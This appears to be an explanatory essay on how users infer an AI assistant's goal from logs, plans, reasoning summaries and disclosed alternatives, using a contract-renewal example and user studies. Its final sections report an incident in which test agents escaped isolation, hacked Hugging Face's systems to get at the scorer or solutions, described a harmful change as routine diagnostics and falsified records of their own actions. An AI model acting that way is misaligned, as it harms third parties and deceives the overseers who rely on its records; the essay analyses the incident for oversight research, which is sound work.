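Users also form an opinion of the system, which may affect how seriously they take its alternatives. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 116 people the same 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label and an explanation. Participants believed an AI system had produced the labels. Of the 40 labels, 21 were wrong, and some people saw all the wrong ones first while others saw all the correct ones first.

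People who had studied insects lost trust in the system if its errors came first, and still distrusted it when it was later correct. Those who saw the correct labels first adjusted their trust when the errors began. The belief-adjustment model predicts this adjustment but not the lasting distrust, because it implies that good evidence should greatly improve a low opinion. Novices trusted the system too much in either order, since they often couldn't tell that a label was wrong.

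A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), describes another experiment in which early impressions affected performance as well as trust. People who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, who underestimated the system.

First impressions had much less effect when people checked each output themselves. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI system had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. In the first experiment, the system's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% over the session for some people, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed at 60% for the rest.

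The order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the system, but none on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. In the second experiment, participants worked through two sessions and believed the system had been updated in between. The order of good and bad sessions didn't affect their agreement with it. In both experiments, order had only a small, inconsistent effect on the quality of participants' corrections.

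A user can check whether an assistant copied a price correctly, just as Pesenti's participants could check a box. The assistant's goal is harder to check because no single log entry shows it. A user trying to infer that goal is therefore closer to Nourani's novices, though neither experiment asked people to infer a goal or showed them alternatives.

### Reasons to wait

A full set of alternatives is much smaller after the agent has acted. A job with ten choices of two options each has 1,024 possible plans at the start. Afterwards, the user can understand most of the alternatives by looking at the ten options the agent rejected. The GPs coped with 17 early suggestions, but nobody could usefully read a thousand plans beforehand.

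Late disclosure can also include results. A user deciding between suppliers will find real quotes more useful than an early note that other firms may be cheaper. However, the agent usually has results only for its own plan. To get results for the alternatives, it has to carry out part of each one or simulate it, which takes time and may give the wrong answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue for showing alternatives after the agent finishes, so that it can work without interrupting anyone. They note that many users don't want to watch an agent work. Their experiment varied the number of alternatives but not the timing, so it can't show whether people would have done better if they had seen the alternatives earlier.

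The main risk is that the user may learn of an alternative too late to choose it. An assistant can reduce this risk by doing all the reversible work first and pausing before a step that it can't undo. In the Harlow case, it could collect the quotes and draft the letter, then show the user Harlow's offer next to the others before sending anything. She would know the outcomes and could still intervene. She would have to remember or reread the earlier steps to understand how the assistant made its choice, but the log would help.

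This arrangement has a drawback if the user wants to monitor the agent. Until the pause, she may be wrong about its goal, and some actions that seem reversible are not. For example, once the assistant has asked rival firms for prices, Harlow may hear about it.

### At the branching point

A third option is to show an alternative just before the agent chooses between it and something else. The user doesn't have to remember it for long, earlier choices have already removed many irrelevant options, and she can still object. Zakershahrak and colleagues' timed method had similar advantages for explanations of single actions, although their participants knew the goal. However, the user has to pay attention whenever a choice comes up.

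The assistant can disclose alternatives at this point by asking a *clarifying question*. If it asks "Should I renew with Harlow or look for another supplier?", the user learns which goals it is considering, and her answer determines which one it pursues.

The assistant could ask before it starts, when the user is still thinking about the job, but it may not know which questions matter because it hasn't yet found Harlow's offer. If it asks during the job, it can be specific, but the user may be busy with something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accept that such interruptions can help by prompting people to consider other options, but argue that the interruptions become a burden when a complex task requires many assumptions.

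A simple rule is to ask when the expected harm from guessing wrong is greater than the inconvenience of the question. If a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of the user's time and a question takes two minutes, the assistant should ask when it thinks the chance of a mistake is above one in 15. Before an irreversible step, a much smaller doubt would justify asking. The rule works only if the assistant notices that there is a choice and can estimate its own uncertainty reasonably well.

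People may dislike interruptions more than the harm to their work warrants. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) cites an experiment in which a robot asked participants about their intentions. Participants experienced the questions as interruptions, even though the researchers measured no interference with the participants' work.

### Continuous display or on request

*Progressive disclosure* means showing a little information at first and letting people open more when they want it. It reduces interruptions, but people have to realise that they need more. In an experiment with 279 participants, Amitai and colleagues compared showing information on request, showing it continuously, and not showing it at all. The agent had to infer the person's goal, the reverse of the Harlow case.

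Each participant played a worker walking to one of several stations on a grid. The agent had to fetch the right tool and bring it to that station without knowing which one the worker had in mind. When the worker moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. It acted once a station's probability exceeded 0.95. With two equally likely stations, a single step away from the first raised the second's probability to 0.952, which was enough for the agent to act.

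One group always saw which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see them by clicking a button, and a third never saw them. The groups did not differ significantly in how many steps the pair took, how long they needed, or how hard the participants found the task. In the group with the button, participants who clicked it more often were neither more successful nor more satisfied.

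Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing the agent's inferences improved people's perception of the collaboration. They base this on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. For example, 36% of those who never saw the agent's inferences expressed confusion about its behaviour, while 49% of those who always saw them described trying to influence it. Satisfaction ratings, however, did not differ significantly between the groups.

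The experiment shows that people may like knowing what an agent believes about them without working better as a result. It provides little evidence on whether seeing an agent's alternatives would help an observer identify its goal sooner, because participants already knew the goal, which was their own, and could watch the agent's movements for signs that it had understood.

The risk of showing alternatives only on request is clearer in medicine. Kostopoulou and colleagues mention a trial of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses when a doctor consults it. Junior doctors sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time. People who are confident but wrong have little reason to ask for alternatives. In the Harlow case, a user who is sure the assistant is renewing the contract would probably not click a button marked "other options".

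### An experiment on timing and goals

None of these experiments both varied when people saw an agent's alternatives and measured whether they identified its goal. The GP trial comes closest in design, but its participants were diagnosing illnesses. The rover study measured goal identification but always showed the critique last.

A suitable experiment could use recordings of an AI assistant at work, each stopped before the assistant's goal became obvious. In half the recordings, the early steps would suggest the wrong goal. All participants would see the same list of candidate goals from the start, including "something else", because otherwise those who saw alternatives early might do better only because the alternatives had brought a goal to mind.

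One group would never see what else the assistant could have done. Three other groups would see the same alternatives, one before the job, one just before each choice, and one after the last recorded step. A fifth group could open them whenever they liked. The researchers would choose the alternatives without regard to the assistant's goal, so that the selection gave no clues about it.

Participants would give a probability for each goal at the end, and half would also do so after every step. Comparing the two halves would show whether stating a guess makes people stick to it. Half would be able to reread the log, and half would be able to stop the assistant. The main measures would be the final probability participants gave the true goal, how early they settled on it as the most likely, and how much work the assistant wasted. Trust would be a separate measure.

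| Possible reason why timing matters | Predicted result | Test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| None: people reason like the ideal observer | Everyone who sees all the alternatives ends with the same probabilities | The groups agree whether or not they can reread the log |
| Memory | Late disclosure leads to more wrong goals | The gap closes when people can reread the log |
| Attention | Disclosure at each choice works best | The advantage grows as the researchers add irrelevant alternatives |
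| Anchoring on a first guess | After late disclosure, people stay too close to that guess | The effect is stronger in people who had to state a guess early |
| Too much weight on the latest information | After late disclosure, people move too far from their first guess | They do so even when the alternative is weak evidence |
| Acting in between | Early disclosure and disclosure at each choice reduce wasted work | The benefit appears only when people can stop the assistant |

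Several of these could be true at once, and anchoring and recency could cancel out in the averages, so the researchers would need to look at individual answers too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the GP trial's 69% versus 65%, they would need about 350 people per group, each doing nine jobs. This figure holds if answers from the same person are as similar as Kostopoulou and colleagues assumed. The GP trial had about 100 people per group.

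## What do users of AI assistants see of the plan, and is it enough?

The user with the Harlow contract has so far worked from an activity log. Assistants built on language models can also show their work by proposing a plan and waiting for approval, keeping a running task list, displaying their *tool calls* (the instructions they send to other programs, such as to run a search or change a file), summarising their reasoning, or writing a report at the end. Users see these displays at different times and can infer different things about the goal from them.

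| What the user sees | Part of the plan space it covers | When | What it can reveal about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for approval | One proposed plan, often in outline | Before the assistant acts | The goal, if some step suits only one goal |
| Task list | Headings for the finished and remaining steps | During the job | Roughly where the job is heading, if the headings are specific |
| Tool calls | The actions so far, which form a plan prefix if the list is complete | During or after | Whatever the actions themselves support |
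| Reasoning summary | Reasons for some steps, and sometimes rejected alternatives | During or after | The goal the assistant claims to have |
| Final report | Results and a selection of steps | After | The claimed goal, perhaps too late to change anything |

Suppose the assistant proposes to collect Harlow's prices, ask three rival firms for quotes and then write to Harlow. The user now knows more than she did from the first entries in the log, because she learns about the rival firms before the assistant contacts any of them. But the plan still fits two goals, since the letter could use the quotes to bargain for a discount or could give Harlow notice. She would learn even less from a task list, where the last step might read "finalise contract".

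An assistant differs from the robot on the grid in four ways that affect these inferences. The user has no fixed list of goals to choose from. The assistant writes about its own goal, and may do so inaccurately. Its records can be too long to read, and it may share the work with other agents that each show only part of the plan.

### Approving a plan

When an assistant submits a plan for approval, the user can see every planned step while she can still change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much this helps. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. One group could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. A second group could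 approve or correct each action as it came up, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and catch errors during execution, so the assistant did better on the tasks. But involvement didn't help them judge when to trust the assistant. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting it when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and sometimes made a plan worse.

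Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and He and colleagues counted a "yes" as right only if the plan had scored five out of five. One wrong or missing detail ruled out that score, so someone could understand exactly what a plan was for and still be marked wrong for overlooking a missing date. Participants also had the task in front of them, so they knew what the assistant was supposed to achieve. The experiment shows that people can approve a plan that won't work, but not how well they can tell from a plan what an assistant is trying to do.

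A single plan also leaves out the alternatives. In the data analysis experiment described earlier, people relied more on an extreme result when they saw no other results.

People may like to see the steps whether or not this improves their judgement. Kirmayr et al. (2026) compared an in-car voice assistant that announced its planned steps and intermediate results with one that stayed silent until its final answer. The 45 participants had a second task at the same time. They trusted the assistant more when it announced its steps, thought it was faster and found the work less demanding. In interviews, they said they wanted an assistant to reveal a lot at first and less once it had proved reliable, depending on the stakes. An assistant that followed this preference would show less of its plan to users who trusted it more, so they might be slower than other users to notice that they had misunderstood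 its goal.

### Goals the user has not thought of

The user's own request narrows down the assistant's possible goals, but "sort out the Harlow contract" covers several, and the assistant may have misunderstood her. She can allow for this by keeping some probability aside for goals she hasn't thought of. Suppose she gives renewal and a change of supplier 0.45 each and "something else" 0.10. The assistant then opens the staff pension records. If she thinks this step had a 5% chance under each of the named goals and a 30% chance under something else, the probability of something else becomes

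$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 0.40$$

The 30% is the weak point because it rests on a guess. She can work out what an assistant would do to renew a contract, but "something else" doesn't specify a plan, so she has to guess how likely any step would be. The result gives her a reason to investigate, but she can't tell from it what the assistant's goal is with the pension records.

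### The user's, the agent's and the designer's goals

A user can correctly infer an agent's goal and still miss its designer's goal. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) distinguish the user, the agent, and the designer who built the agent or arranged its surroundings. For example, a recommendation system's stated aim is to find products that a customer will enjoy, while its designer wants her to spend more money. Caglar and colleagues argue that explaining only the agent's choice can mislead her by drawing her attention away from the designer.

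In the Harlow case, the user wants cheaper paper, and the assistant's goal may be to find the supplier with the lowest price. But the company that makes the assistant might earn a commission from one online marketplace and have set up the assistant to search only there. Every step in the log would still fit the assistant's goal, and the user couldn't learn about the commission from the log.

Caglar and colleagues extend model reconciliation, in which a robot corrects the observer's beliefs until its plan makes sense to her. They add a *designer explanation* with two parts. The first gives the user the facts she needs to see that every optimal plan in this setting also achieves the designer's goal. The second identifies something the designer controls that, if it were different, would allow an optimal plan that doesn't achieve that goal.

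Suppose the operator of the robot on the open grid watches through its camera, and the building's owner wants her to see an advertising screen at (1,0). The owner blocks the square at (0,1), directly above the start, so a robot taking a shortest route to B must first move right, past the screen. The robot can truthfully explain that the way up is blocked. The designer explanation adds that every shortest route to B now passes the screen, and that 15 of the 21 shortest routes would avoid it if the owner removed the block.

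This is the same block that earlier made the robot's goal clear from its first move. An observer choosing between A and B correctly infers B but learns nothing about the owner.

To write such an explanation, a program needs a guess about the designer's goal and a list of things the designer could have changed. Caglar and colleagues expect that designers would rarely provide the program, since they may prefer to keep the goal hidden. The user, or whoever builds the program for her, would first have to suspect something like the commission.

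### What an assistant writes about its work

An assistant can reason at length about a job without telling the user what she needs to know. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service agents that had a "think" tool for writing out reasoning the customer couldn't see. They tested five language models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, on three kinds of service task. Requiring an agent to use the tool before each step lowered its average success rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task, though some of the differences were small. More private reasoning didn't reliably lead to longer replies, and in several settings the replies got shorter.

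In one example, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order. An agent without the notepad tells her that it can only cancel the whole order, and she decides to keep the order. An agent with the notepad privately notes that it should confirm the details with her. It doesn't mention the rule but asks her to confirm her reason for cancelling, and she confirms it. The example shows what an agent can leave out, but not how a person would have responded, because the customer was another language model.

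Li and colleagues list five kinds of information an agent should disclose: corrections of the user's mistakes, the user's options, the constraints on those options, the consequences of each choice, and relevant facts the agent looked up without being asked. In failed conversations, agents most often left out corrections and constraints. A simple instruction to disclose such information reduced the harm done by compulsory note-taking.

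Options and constraints are facts about the plan space, so leaving them out also makes the agent's actions harder to interpret. If the agent can't cancel the hose alone and cancels the whole order, a customer who doesn't know about this constraint may conclude that it misunderstood her.

A summary of an assistant's reasoning may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a language model writes the summary from the log, it infers the goal from the same steps the user can see. If she starts with equal priors and the log is three times as likely under a change of supplier as under renewal, the probability of a change is 0.75. If the summary then names a change of supplier as the goal and she treats it as separate evidence of the same strength, she counts the same steps twice and arrives at 0.90.

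### Long records and divided work

Language models process text in *tokens*, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. A record of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words and would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The one diagnostic action might be a single line. A user who can't read the record depends on a summary, and the person or program that writes the summary selects which actions she sees.

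People who build systems of several cooperating agents disagree about how much to show. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology organisation who had built such systems and used them at work. One thought developers need detail to find faults, while other users benefit more from summaries that build trust. Another wanted both groups to be able to follow the agents' messages step by step. Two thought users should know a system's limits, and one of them pointed out that companies very rarely list what a product can't do.

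A list of limits would help an observer work out which alternatives the agent actually had. A summary meant to build trust could make this harder, because it may leave out the unusual step that would have made her question her first guess. Naik and colleagues interviewed a few early adopters at one organisation about their opinions, but did not test what users understood.

When several agents share a job, a user may learn little from any one agent's record. Suppose the Harlow assistant passes work to three other agents. One reads old invoices, one collects prices, and one checks how much notice the contract requires. If each record is 1.5 times as likely under a change of supplier as under renewal, a user who reads only one raises her probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.60. If she reads all three and they give independent evidence, her probability rises to 0.77.

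### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill by requiring each agent to obtain secret data from a practice target using one specified weakness. According to an early article by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

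METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than for the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

The same actions fit both accounts. An agent that looks for records of earlier test runs may want to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer judged it. The investigators therefore needed evidence beyond the actions. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

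The agents' reasoning revealed a mistaken belief that explains the attack. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved in the required way. They soon found another way to work out the secret data, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had.

An observer who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed, could have dismissed the motive that METR found most likely. Suppose the attack counts as three units of wasted effort for an agent that only wants to pass, and none for an agent that wants access to other companies' systems. With equal priors and $b = 1$, the simple cost rule gives the wish to pass a probability of only 0.05. If the observer learns of the agents' false belief and stops counting the attack as wasted effort, the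 probability rises to 0.5. She has to judge the agents' efforts by their beliefs, just as she had to judge the robot's moves by its map.

### How firm is METR's conclusion?

METR used AI programs to label the motives expressed in the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. Each agent could have several labels.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
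| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels. When the program assigned each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60 and solutions or other agents' records to about 30. If 16 of the first group belonged in the second, the second group would be the larger one. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

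METR also had some evidence from behaviour. Many agents were already very confident their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. One agent that coordinated many others hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice targets, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents found no connection. Dropping a plan once it no longer serves a goal is good evidence of that goal. However, this agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time rather than lost interest.

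METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator. The transcript of such an agent may contain its instructions without the reason for them. The agents also did not necessarily share one goal. OpenAI designed this version of the test to measure hacking skill. Most of the agents apparently wanted to pass, but some risked their own chance of passing to get information for the others.

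The agents sometimes wrote false things for others to read. One, for example, described a harmful change to Hugging Face's files as routine diagnostics. The agents' private reasoning was often more open about breaking the rules. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so they would have little reason to worry about a scorer reading it. Even so, frank reasoning does not prove that the reasons an agent wrote down caused its actions.

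The reasoning also included at least one option that an agent rejected. The agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the other agents for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. A list of tool calls would not show that it had considered sending the email.

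The records have gaps and errors. METR estimates that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the period it studied. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, although METR reports that OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those marked in the text.

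Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. Many were several million tokens long, and even at one million each, reading them all would take about 65,000 hours. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and its summary of the false description case didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Results also depended on how strictly METR defined a motive. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser definitions gave about 50%.

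According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, METR and Redwood's assessment informed the company's own analysis, so any agreement between OpenAI and METR about the motive is not independent confirmation.

An experiment could separate the two motives better than more reading could. Researchers could rerun the test in a sealed simulation, give some agents a full description of the scorer and others a collection of solutions, and see which group stopped pursuing Hugging Face. METR could not try this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
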